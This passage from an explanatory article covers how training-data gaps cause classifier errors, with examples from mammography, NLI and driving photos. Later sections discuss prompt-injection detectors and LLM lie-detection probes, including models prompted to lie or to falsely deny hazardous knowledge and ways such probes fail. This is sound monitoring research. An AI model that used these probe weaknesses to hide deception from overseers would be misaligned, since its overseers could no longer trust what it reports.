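| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

DistilBERT missed more than half the malicious examples in code. TF-IDF wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts. DistilBERT wrongly flagged about the same share on average, but its rate varied widely across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points.

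These errors would occur if DistilBERT's scores ran low on code and both detectors' scores ran high on legal text. In that case, lowering DistilBERT's cut-off to catch more malicious text in code would cause even more false alarms on legal text. But error rates at a single cut-off can't confirm this explanation, because they would look the same if the detectors had confused harmless and malicious texts.

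Shire and Kim tried every cut-off on another kind of input, harmless prompts that discuss security or instructions for AI systems. They looked for a cut-off that kept F1 on the ordinary test set at 0.95 or more and flagged at most 10% of 872 such prompts from public sources. They found none for any of their three trained detectors in any of five training runs. DeBERTa, another fine-tuned language model, had the best average, flagging 22.6% of the harmless prompts. In one run, it gave about a third of the full set of harmless security prompts a score of 0.9 or more, so changing the cut-off slightly would not have helped.

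The same experiment shows why typical cases can be a poor basis for choosing a cut-off. DeBERTa's best cut-off on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five runs, but its F1 on the ordinary test set barely varied. If a classifier separates typical cases well, almost any cut-off works for them, and the choice matters mainly for other inputs.

### Choosing between a new cut-off and new data

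Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set the cut-offs for a Google breast screening system using British mammograms from around 2016, then ran it silently alongside radiologists in 2023 and 2024 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and new images. But the system would have called back 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. One probable cause was newer X-ray equipment, and changing the cut-off fixed much of the problem.

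After about two weeks, the researchers raised the cut-offs, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They didn't yet know which women had cancer, so they aimed for a call-back rate within two percentage points of the radiologist's. Only the first service met that target. Kelly and colleagues expect new cut-offs to be enough for moderate changes, but think large changes in how images are taken may require retraining.

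A Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), may be a case of the second kind. It tested a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine. The system's median score was 10 on Siemens images, 8 on GE images and 3 on Philips images. With the same cut-off for all three, it caught 90.5% of cancers on Siemens images and 90.5% on GE images, but 65.7% on Philips images. Lowering the cut-off for Philips images raised detection there to 77.1%, or 27 of 35 cancers, but also raised the false positive rate from 4.6% to 8.0%. Radiologists had caught 33 of the 35 with fewer false positives.

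Blum and colleagues suspect that the system had seen too few Philips images in training. An executive at the system's maker told them that most of the training images came from other brands. The researchers also mention differences in image processing as a possible cause. The figures are imprecise because there were so few cancers, and they are probably too favorable because the researchers chose and tested the cut-offs on the same women.

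In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that probes for detecting misuse did worse on long inputs when trained only on short ones. Fixing this required more than a new cut-off. New probe designs largely solved the length problem, but good performance across other kinds of input also required more varied training data.

A new cut-off for a group of inputs is enough if the classifier ranks those inputs well and the developer can tell which inputs belong to the group. A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each X-ray machine because it knows which machine took each image. A detector that receives unlabelled text may first have to identify the text as a news article or an encyclopedia entry. If it can't, it has to use the same cut-off for both.

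The ranking has to be better when fewer false alarms are acceptable. The invented classifier at the start of this section has an AUROC of 0.983 and catches 91% of positives at a 5% false positive rate, but only 46% at a 0.1% rate. A company that screens millions of mostly harmless messages might need a rate that low, and would then need a better classifier.

Setting a cut-off takes much less data than retraining. To set the false positive rate, a developer needs only negatives from the regime, which are often easy to collect. With 1,000 negatives, an estimated rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. At a rate of 0.1%, however, 1,000 negatives would produce only about one false alarm, so stricter limits require far more negatives. To check how many positives the classifier still catches, the developer also needs positives from the regime.

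If no cut-off gives acceptable error rates within the regime, the developer needs training data that cover it, or sometimes a different kind of classifier. Retraining changes the scores, so the developer has to choose the cut-off again. After training on artem9k, RoBERTa ranked news articles nearly perfectly, but with the cut-off left at 0.5 it missed half the AI texts.

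## How to find a gap and test whether it causes the failure

Collecting training data is expensive, so a developer should first find out which kinds of examples the dataset lacks and whether their absence causes the errors. Finding the gaps is fairly mechanical if every example has recorded attributes, such as the time of day for a photograph or the age of a patient.

### Counting combinations of attributes

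A dataset can have plenty of night photographs and plenty of rainy ones but hardly any of rainy nights. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a systematic way to find such combinations. It describes a group of examples by a pattern, which specifies some attributes and leaves the rest open. The pattern "night, rain" matches every photograph of a rainy night, whatever the location. A pattern is uncovered if the number of examples matching it is below a threshold the developer chooses.

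The method reports only the most general uncovered patterns, called maximal uncovered patterns, because a full list would be repetitive. For example, if a dataset has too few rainy nights, it also has too few rainy nights in cities and on country roads. An uncovered pattern is maximal if leaving any one of its values open gives a pattern with enough examples.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 driving photographs with three recorded attributes, and sets the threshold at 30.

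| | City | Country road |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 520 | 200 |
| Day, rain | 140 | 22 |
| Night, dry | 100 | 5 |
| Night, rain | 3 | 10 |

Every single value has at least 30 photographs, and the rarest, night, has 118. Two of the twelve possible pairs of values have fewer than 30. "Night, rain" has 13 and "night, country" has 15. Four of the eight full combinations also have fewer than 30, but three of them are special cases of those two pairs. The fourth, "day, rain, country", has 22. It is maximal because every pair within it has at least 30, with 162 photographs of rainy days, 222 of country roads by day and 32 of country roads in the rain. The dataset therefore has six uncovered patterns, three of them maximal.

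### Searching without counting everything

Three binary attributes give 27 patterns, since each attribute can take either value or be left unspecified. Seventeen attributes give about 129 million. Asudeh and colleagues reduce the work by using the fact that making a pattern more specific can never increase the number of examples it matches.

Their top-down search starts with no attribute values set and adds one at a time. In the driving example, it counts all the photographs, then those with each of the six single values, then those with each of the twelve pairs. When it finds that "night, rain" has only 13 examples, it records that pattern and skips any more specific ones. Only five of the eight full combinations are left to count, so it makes 24 counts instead of 27. It also puts the attributes in a fixed order and adds values only for attributes that come after the last one set, so it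 reaches "night, rain" from "night" but not again from "rain".

The bottom-up search starts with the counts for the eight full combinations and adds them to get counts for more general patterns, so "night, rain" gets 3 + 10 = 13. If a pattern has enough examples, so does every pattern more general than it. The search therefore only has to add up counts for patterns whose more specific versions all have too few examples. Here there are three such pairs ("night, rain", "night, country" and "rain, country"), which brings the total to 11 counts. Bottom-up is faster than top-down when most combinations have enough examples, and slower when most don't.

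A third search, DeepDiver, follows one branch down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then climbs back up to the most general uncovered version. It can then rule out everything above and below that pattern. In tests on a million Airbnb listings, DeepDiver roughly matched or beat the faster of the other two searches at every threshold. All three finished within two minutes for up to 17 attributes.

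### Choosing what to collect

One new example can count towards several patterns. In the driving dataset, "night, rain" needs 17 more photographs and "night, country" needs 15. A photograph of a country road on a rainy night matches both patterns, so 15 of those and two more of rainy nights anywhere would be enough. A developer would then collect 17 photographs instead of the 32 needed if the patterns were treated separately.

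Finding the smallest collection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy approximation that repeatedly picks the combination that matches the most remaining patterns. An expert first lists combinations that make no sense, such as pregnant men, so the algorithm doesn't recommend collecting them.

Their version treats a pattern as dealt with once one chosen combination matches it. *Chameleon* (Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh, 2024) also tracks how many more examples each pattern needs, as in the calculation above. It was applied to a set of 756 face photographs with 40 Black, 19 Hispanic and 10 Middle Eastern people. With a threshold of 100, the three groups needed 60, 81 and 90 more images. No image could count towards two of these groups, so 231 more were needed in total.

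The developer also has to decide how specific to be. With the 17 new driving photographs, every pair of values has enough examples, but some full combinations still don't. Bringing all eight combinations up to 30 examples would take 80 photographs. Asudeh and colleagues recommend starting with the general patterns, since a shortage of Hispanic men, for example, affects more people than a shortage of married Hispanic men under 20.

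The researchers tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 people with criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating risk scores used in courts. They looked at sex, age group, race and marital status, with a threshold of 10 examples. Each value on its own had enough examples, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which were pairs of values. For instance, the dataset included only two widowed Hispanic people, and both had offended repeatedly. After the researchers ruled out some combinations, such as married teenagers, the algorithm selected five kinds of people whose data would cover the remaining pairs.

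### What the counts can miss

The search only finds gaps in attributes that someone has recorded. If nobody recorded which camera took each photograph, the search can't find a gap involving cameras.

A count of attributes also leaves out the label. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the dataset had many photographs of sand and many of grass, so a count of backgrounds would not reveal the gap. To find missing counterexamples, a developer has to treat the label as another attribute and count cows on sand. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) reports such counts for several image datasets. In CUB, a set of bird photographs, 53.9% of the pairings of a class with a visual concept have no training examples. Many of these pairings are probably impossible, since birds of one species mostly look alike, so an expert would have to sort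 the real gaps from the rest.

The number of patterns also grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and 35 binary attributes give about 50 quadrillion. Asudeh and colleagues searched 35 attributes in about ten seconds by checking only the 2,450 patterns with one or two values, but this misses any gap that appears only when three or more attributes combine. Even the list of maximal patterns can be too long to read. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand at a threshold of 50. In a worst case that the researchers construct, a dataset of 20 examples with 20 attributes has 184,776 maximal patterns.

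A fixed threshold is another weakness, because some regimes are harder to learn than others. Asudeh and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 30, partly because survey researchers recommend 20 to 50 people per minor subgroup. That advice is meant for estimating a group's average, not for training a classifier.

Their own experiment offers some support for the number. They trained a decision tree, a classifier built from a series of simple questions, to predict from the COMPAS data who had reoffended. They kept 20 of the 100 Hispanic women for testing and put 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the others in the training set. With none in the training set, the classifier was right about fewer than half of the test women. Accuracy for the test women rose as they added more and began to level off at around 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. But the test group had only 20 women, so each one accounts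 for five percentage points of the result.

The same experiment shows why counting examples is not enough. When the researchers removed everyone in the "other races" category of one sex from the training data, accuracy on the removed group was 59% for men and 39% for women. Both groups had zero examples, but the men apparently resembled people still in the training data more closely. NPMI measures whether two things appear together less often than chance would predict, which a raw count can't show.

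### Data without attribute labels

Most collections of images and text lack attribute labels such as gender. An existing classifier can fill them in, but its labels can be badly wrong. Mousavi and colleagues tried a gender classifier from DeepFace, a face recognition toolkit. In one dataset, only 8% of the people it labelled as women were women. At that rate, a dataset with 100 people labelled as women might contain only about eight women, plus any the classifier missed, and a developer with a threshold of 50 would wrongly conclude that women were covered.

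One proposal is to ask crowd workers about batches of images instead of single images. A worker looks at a batch and says whether it contains any women. If the answer is no, the batch needs no more questions. If it is yes, the algorithm splits the batch in half and workers check each half the same way, until they have found enough women to reach the threshold. If a set of 10,000 photographs contained no women, workers could establish this with 200 questions about batches of 50, instead of 10,000 questions about single photographs.

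*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) uses models to fill in missing ages, genders and skin types for a collection of 1.1 million skin images. Children made up 2.8% of the images with recorded ages and 3.0% of the whole collection once the missing ages were filled in. The researchers conclude that children are also scarce in the unlabelled images. This evidence is weaker if the models were trained on the labelled images, because they might then be bad at recognising groups that those images lack.

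For language models, *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) replaces hand-chosen attributes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into separate concepts. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 concepts. If a benchmark's questions rarely activate one of them, the benchmark may have a gap in that concept.

### Grouping inputs by how the classifier behaves

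Another approach is to look for groups of inputs on which the classifier does badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes early methods that searched through recorded attributes. Later methods cluster examples by their position in a model's internal space.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They then clustered 22,281 test images using the network's predictions and features from a general image-and-text model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 resulting groups, but only from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded attributes such as age, sex and race.

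They checked which recorded attributes were unusually frequent in each cluster. The angle of the X-ray mattered a lot, and pacemakers were typical of one of the clusters where the network performed worst. Other differences remained unexplained. For example, the network caught 39% of the enlarged hearts in one cluster and 15% in another, though both contained many patients with tubes or other support devices.

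Some of the wide range in accuracy comes from the way the clusters were formed. In the worst cluster, the network labelled almost every image positive, so it correctly classified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. Clustering by predictions tends to group an overconfident network's positive predictions together, so this cluster may not correspond to any recognisable kind of patient.

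*AIA²* (2026), which presents a method for text, points out that grouping texts by meaning alone ignores where the classifier goes wrong, while grouping them by predictions alone mixes unrelated texts. Its method combines both kinds of grouping, as Bissoto and colleagues do for X-rays.

Researchers often check these methods on datasets whose weak groups they already know. In MetaShift, one of the datasets in *CB-SLICE* (2026), a standard network correctly classifies 96.4% of indoor cats but only 68.0% of outdoor cats, while it does worse on indoor dogs than on outdoor dogs. A method that works should identify outdoor cats and indoor dogs as the weak groups without being given these groups in advance.

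A cluster with many errors is not necessarily a coverage gap. *SafeFix* (2025) looks for "rare-case bugs", which must have both an error rate well above the overall rate and few matching examples in the training set. Clustering test images establishes only the high error rate, so someone still has to count the matching training images. A regime missing from both the training and test sets won't form a cluster.

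### Does the classifier use the pattern?

Even a clear pattern in the training data may have no effect on a particular classifier. In MNLI, the odds that two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a classifier trained on MNLI might not rely on that word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for such patterns and the test of whether a classifier uses them.

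A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that can check any text for it. A program keeps the patterns that correlate with the same label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier becomes less confident in the label that correlates with the pattern, it was using the pattern.

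BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns in MNLI, and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six. For classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, no pattern passed the test, and retraining to correct for the patterns didn't help. This suggests that fixing every odd correlation in a dataset would waste effort.

### Testing the cause with a few added examples

A regime can have few training examples and a high error rate without one causing the other. For example, photographs taken in fog might be rare in a dataset and also hard for any classifier. Editing the inputs, as Ravuru and Srivastava's method does, can't show whether the shortage of examples causes the errors, because that depends on what would happen with different training data.

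*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes a way to test whether a gap in the training data causes a classifier's failure. The method fine-tunes the trained classifier on a small number of examples of the kind it fails on, then retests it on both the original test set and new examples of that kind.

They see three main possible outcomes:

- The gap closes and performance on the original test set holds up. The classifier was able to handle the new examples, so the original training data probably lacked them.
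- Nothing changes. The problem may lie in the type of classifier, which can't learn the regime even after seeing some of it.
- Performance on the original test set falls. The new examples conflict with the old ones in some way, for instance because the labels have different proportions or because one of the datasets contains shortcuts that the other doesn't.

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" (Liu et al., 2019) used six challenge sets. Five were for language inference, and other researchers had made them mostly by altering pairs from MultiNLI. On these five, the paper tested ESIM and Decomposable Attention, which had both done badly on HANS. The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, consists of questions about a passage that ends with a misleading extra sentence. The paper tested two question-answering models on it, BiDAF and QANet. It fine-tuned the models on samples of different sizes from each challenge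 set, up to 1,000 examples.

| Challenge set | What is unusual about it | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Gap closes. ESIM needs 100 examples to close over 90% of it |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Gap closes. ESIM needs 100 examples to close over 90% of it |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little change on either test set |
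| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change on either test set |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | Gap closes with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for Decomposable Attention, but original accuracy falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | BiDAF closes over 60% of the gap with 400 examples, but its original score falls by 7% |

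A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set, so the first two results are good evidence that the classifiers failed because the training data lacked something easy to add. They are weaker evidence about word overlap or negation in general, because the added phrases are always the same and mean nothing, and a classifier only has to learn to ignore them.

The result is harder to interpret when accuracy doesn't change. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a weakness in the model. They also tried a version of ESIM that reads words letter by letter, and it did no better on misspellings. But if a pattern takes thousands of examples to learn, accuracy would also stay the same after a few hundred. In the formula from Rolf and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.2, doubling a group's examples removes only about 13% of the error that depends on them. A developer who sees no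 improvement should try a larger sample before blaming the classifier. The length-mismatch result matters little in practice, since ESIM's accuracy there was only 2.5% lower to begin with.

Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy just by shifting the scores, so the developer should first check the AUROC within the regime to rule out a misplaced cut-off.

### Ruling out quirks of the challenge set

The main objection to this test is that the classifier may learn a quirk of the challenge set instead of the skill it lacked. For example, it seems unlikely that ESIM learned arithmetic from 100 examples in the numerical reasoning set, and Liu and colleagues found that most pairs in the set can be labeled correctly without it. In 35% of the pairs, the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs are labeled "neutral", meaning the second sentence neither follows from the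 first nor contradicts it. Three simple rules about where these phrases appear give the right label for 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs, or 82%.

Lopsided labels cause a similar problem. In a challenge set about antonyms, every pair is a contradiction. A classifier could score perfectly after fine-tuning by always answering "contradiction", so Liu and colleagues left that set out of their main analysis.

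Two controls help with this objection. One is to test the classifier on another set for the same regime that someone else built in a different way, and that is therefore unlikely to have the same quirks. The other is to fine-tune another copy of the classifier on the same number of unrelated examples, which shows how much of the improvement comes from extra training alone. Liu and colleagues used neither control. In the following invented example, a developer fine-tunes a classifier on night photographs from one camera and tests it on night photographs from two cameras.

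| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, typical cases | Accuracy, night, camera A | Accuracy, night, camera B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 95% | 60% | 62% |
| 200 daytime photographs | 95% | 64% | 65% |
| 200 night photographs from camera A | 94% | 90% | 75% |

Without controls, the developer would see a gain of 30 percentage points on night photographs. Four of those points also appear with daytime photographs, so the night photographs account for 26 points on camera A, but only 10 on camera B. The missing night examples cause some of the errors, but much of the improvement on camera A probably comes from the classifier learning what that camera's pictures look like.

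### Later results with the test

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, studied what a model learns from Adversarial SQuAD. The misleading sentence always comes last in each passage, so a model could do well by ignoring the end. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a small language model, on 100 to 700 examples, then tested it on a version of the challenge set with each passage's sentences shuffled and on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions.

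They compared three ways of choosing examples for fine-tuning: picking them at random, picking only from those with a distracting sentence, and picking the most ambiguous ones. They measured ambiguity by how much the model's score on an example varied over five rounds of training. The table gives F1, which here measures how closely the model's answer matches the right one.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
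|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 distracting | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

Fine-tuning on random examples raised the model's score by 10.3 points on the challenge set but only 4.9 on the shuffled version, so about half of the improvement seems to depend on where the misleading sentence is. With the largest random samples, the score on the shuffled version began to fall. Fine-tuning on ambiguous examples raised the two scores more, by 12.4 and 7.0 points. But the shuffled version reuses the same questions and misleading sentences, so it can only show whether the improvement depends on position. Every version of the model scored lower on TriviaQA, an independent dataset, after fine-tuning.

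In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) got the third outcome when they ran the test on RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge whether a sentence follows from a table. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on 100 sentences with changed details, such as a different date. Accuracy on changed sentences with a new right answer rose from 51.5% to 57.9%, but accuracy on the original test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%.

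Most of that fall may come from the choice of labels rather than from a conflict between the two kinds of sentence. None of the changed sentences had the label "neutral". On original examples with the other two labels, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so the model had probably become worse mainly at recognising neutral sentences. Fine-tuning on tables with altered facts instead lowered accuracy on those same two labels by about six points, which the missing label can't explain.

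Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, avoided most of the loss by mixing ordinary examples into the fine-tuning data. They tested ELECTRA-small on SNLI pairs after adding a misleading word, such as "nobody" or "cats", to the start of the second sentence. When the second sentence followed from the first, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 25.8%. Random words lowered it only to 71.2%, so most of the drop came from the particular words rather than the odd phrasing. After fine-tuning on 3,000 ordinary and 3,000 altered pairs, accuracy on the altered sentences returned to 90.1%, and accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by less than two points for every label. However, the same misleading words may have appeared in both fine-tuning and testing, so the model could have learned to ignore only those words.

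Larger language models have given mixed results. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) fine-tuned a model on several kinds of question that language models tend to get wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 3.0%, but almost all of that came from one kind of question, where it rose by 23.6%. On another kind it fell by 5.5%. The researchers also split the questions by subject area, which is a harder test because the model can't rely on having seen similar topics. The large improvement remained, at 28.6%, while accuracy on five other kinds of question was lower than before fine-tuning. The model had evidently lacked suitable examples of the kind that improved. The other kinds might need a different model or far more data.

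A developer who can train a model from scratch can also run the test in reverse by removing a regime from the training data, as Asudeh and colleagues did with Hispanic women. *MAPLE* (2026) does this with billion-parameter language models, leaving out all the documents from one continent. Labelling the remaining documents with their web address, country and continent did not make up for the missing text, so the models were weak on that continent because they lacked its documents, not because they lacked information about where documents came from.

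## How to add data from other sources and keep typical performance

Once a developer has established that missing examples cause a classifier's errors, the next job is to add some without making the classifier worse on typical cases. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose new examples on which the classifier's wrong rule gives the wrong label.
2. Include every label among them.
3. Check that the labels mean the same thing in the old and new data.
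4. Decide what share of the training set the new examples should make up.
5. Train on the old and new examples together.
6. Test the classifier on the missing regime and on typical cases.

### Choosing examples and checking labels

If a classifier fails on a regime only because it has seen too few examples, any representative examples of that regime should help, but if it has learned a shortcut, the new examples have to contradict the shortcut. For example, another 10,000 photographs of cows on grass would not help a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background.

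Data from each added source needs to include every label, which is easy to overlook. Suppose all the training photographs were taken in daylight, and the developer adds 500 night photographs from a farm, all of cows. The rule "dark pictures show cows" is right for all 500, so the classifier may learn it and then label every camel at night a cow.

Two datasets can also use the same label for different things. In lie detection, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) counts a language model's answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts an answer as a lie only if the model believes the opposite at the time, and notes that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the role's beliefs. The flat-earther's answer could be labeled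 a lie in the first dataset and honest in the second, and a classifier trained on both would get contradictory labels for the same kind of input.

Labels from other sources can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check a public lie-detection dataset built from multiple-choice questions. The model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. Some of those disagreements may be the model's own mistakes, but a developer would want to check a sample by hand before training on such data.

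### Swapped sentences for MNLI

An early test of adding counterexamples used MNLI, the language-inference dataset from which BERT learned to rely on overlapping words. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They paired each sentence with its swapped version and labelled the pair "neutral". Each pair is a counterexample to the overlap rule because its two sentences share all their words.

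They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI's training set and trained BERT on the combined data. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing scores 50% on HANS, the challenge set described earlier.

| Test | No added pairs | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| HANS, overlap rule gives wrong answer | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| – subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
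| – relative clauses | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| – passives | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| HANS, subsequence rule gives wrong answer | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| HANS, constituent rule gives wrong answer | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| HANS, overlap rule gives right answer | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |

(The 28% is an average over 100 training runs. BERT's results on HANS vary a lot from run to run, so it differs from the 16% reported earlier.)

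The 405 pairs amount to about 0.1% of MNLI, and adding three times as many made little further difference. BERT also improved on sentences unlike the added ones. After training with 1,215 added pairs, it correctly classified 83% of test pairs such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists". Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented this grammar but had lacked examples showing that the task required it. BERT barely improved on passives, so it may not have represented their grammar, or it may have needed many more examples.

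The labels were noisy, because swapping the subject and object doesn't always change whether a sentence is true. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. This noise didn't visibly lower performance on MNLI.

Other ways of making examples were much less effective. With 1,215 examples of each kind, accuracy on cases where the overlap rule fails was 31% for sentences turned into the passive and 35% for randomly shuffled words with random labels. It was 44% when the researchers kept the original first sentence from MNLI and swapped only the second. Those pairs usually share fewer words, which probably makes them weaker evidence against the overlap rule.

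The successful version also lowered accuracy from 96% to 77% on pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer. This drop would be hardly noticeable in MNLI's overall score. McCoy and colleagues counted only about 0.5% of MNLI's training pairs as supporting the rule, so if the test data are similar, a 19-point fall on those pairs would lower the overall score by about 0.1 points.

The likely reason is that every added pair was neutral, so BERT could learn to treat complete overlap as a sign that the second sentence does not follow. In another version, half the added examples were swaps and half were passives, including some where the second sentence does follow. With 405 of these, accuracy was 92% where the overlap rule is right and 64% where it is wrong, an average of 78%. With 405 swaps alone, accuracy was 77% and 71%, an average of 74%. However, the mixed set had only half as many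 swaps, which may partly explain why BERT kept more of the overlap rule.

### Separating truth from obedience

A more recent case involves probes that predict from a language model's internal activations whether its answer is true. Researchers commonly train these probes on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. They prompt the model to state a fact and write the reply themselves, for instance "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" or "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa".

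The true replies do what the prompt asked and the false ones don't, so the probe could learn to detect disobedience instead of falsehood, and no training example would separate the two. The recipe includes negated statements ("The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia"), but these counter a different shortcut.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this shortcut by asking Llama 3.3 70B for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. They filled in the model's reply with either the right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", or a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". The probe's AUROC on such pairs was 0.105, so it ranked the false answer as more truthful about 90% of the time.

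They then added questions in which the model's instructions require a false answer. In one, the instructions are to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, so the true answer, "Yes", disobeys the instructions. The training data included both replies, labelled by whether they were true. These questions made up a third of the data, so obedience predicted the right label for only two thirds of the examples, while truth predicted it for all of them.

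The questions also counter a second shortcut, detecting improbable text. A probe might learn this shortcut because language models usually give true answers a higher probability than false ones. In these questions, the false answer had more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

The main test used 1,486 factual questions and 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with reality, such as a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. The model answered each question truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in the persona. A probe could therefore get every label right just by recognising the persona prompt. In a harder version, the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt.

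The new probe's recipe differed from the original in several ways, so the researchers added the changes one at a time. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Ordinary persona answers | Both answers after the persona prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, plain statements, activations from the last token of the statement | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Activations from the end of the model's turn instead | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
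| Statements placed in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| A third topic, chemical symbols | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on the personas came from reading the activations at a different place. The added questions then cut the share of misranked pairs from about 10% to 2% on ordinary persona answers, and from 11.5% to 2.5% with the shared prompt. They also produced nearly all of the improvement on the bracket test. The third topic made no difference.

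The added questions introduced both contradictory instructions and a new format, yes-or-no questions with a system prompt. The comparison has no control that uses this format with ordinary instructions. But the format alone would hardly explain a jump from 0.105 to 1.000 on a test of obedience, so the contradictory instructions are probably the main cause.

A large dataset did not prevent the shortcut. Among the older probes, the one with the largest training set (129,776 responses) scored 0.032 on the bracket test with the same model.

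On Gemma 4 31B, the added questions and the third topic together raised AUROC from 0.672 to 0.964 on ordinary persona answers and from 0.215 to 0.988 with the shared persona prompt. Some shortcuts evidently remain unidentified. Another probe, based on asking the model whether it has just lied, scored at least 0.99 on Gemma 4 in the bracket test and in two tests of other shortcuts, but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. The new probe also had weak spots, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

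None of these tests uses the plain statements that make up the rest of the training data, so they don't show whether the probe still does as well on those.

### When more variety does not help

Adding varied examples is simpler than working out which shortcut a classifier has learned, but it has a mixed record. Cooney and colleagues retrained an established lie-detection probe on more varied honest and deceptive examples. They tested it on trivia answers from more than 30 language models, prompted either to be honest or to lie for many different reasons. The retrained probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original.

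The median doesn't show the large changes in individual models. Accuracy rose for 10 models and fell for 19. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. Some of these changes may come from the cut-off, which the researchers set so that each probe would flag 1% of responses to ordinary instructions. A cut-off chosen that way may suit one set of scores better than another.

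In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a standard dataset, either alone or with added examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration or all three. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of deception. Adding all three types was never the best choice. At the earlier of the two layers they examined, the best addition was exaggeration for one test set, fabrication for another, omission for a third, and nothing for the fourth. They did no significance tests, so the exact order means little, but the results don't support mixing types of lie as a safe default.

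On one of those test sets, where models falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, a standard probe had an AUROC of about 0.14, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe seems to have relied on a shortcut that predicted the wrong label in this test. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites several studies in which probes reversed like this because a feature that correlated with lying in the training data correlated with honesty in the test data. It also cites work in which a probe trained on pooled data from several settings only matched the best probe trained on a single setting.

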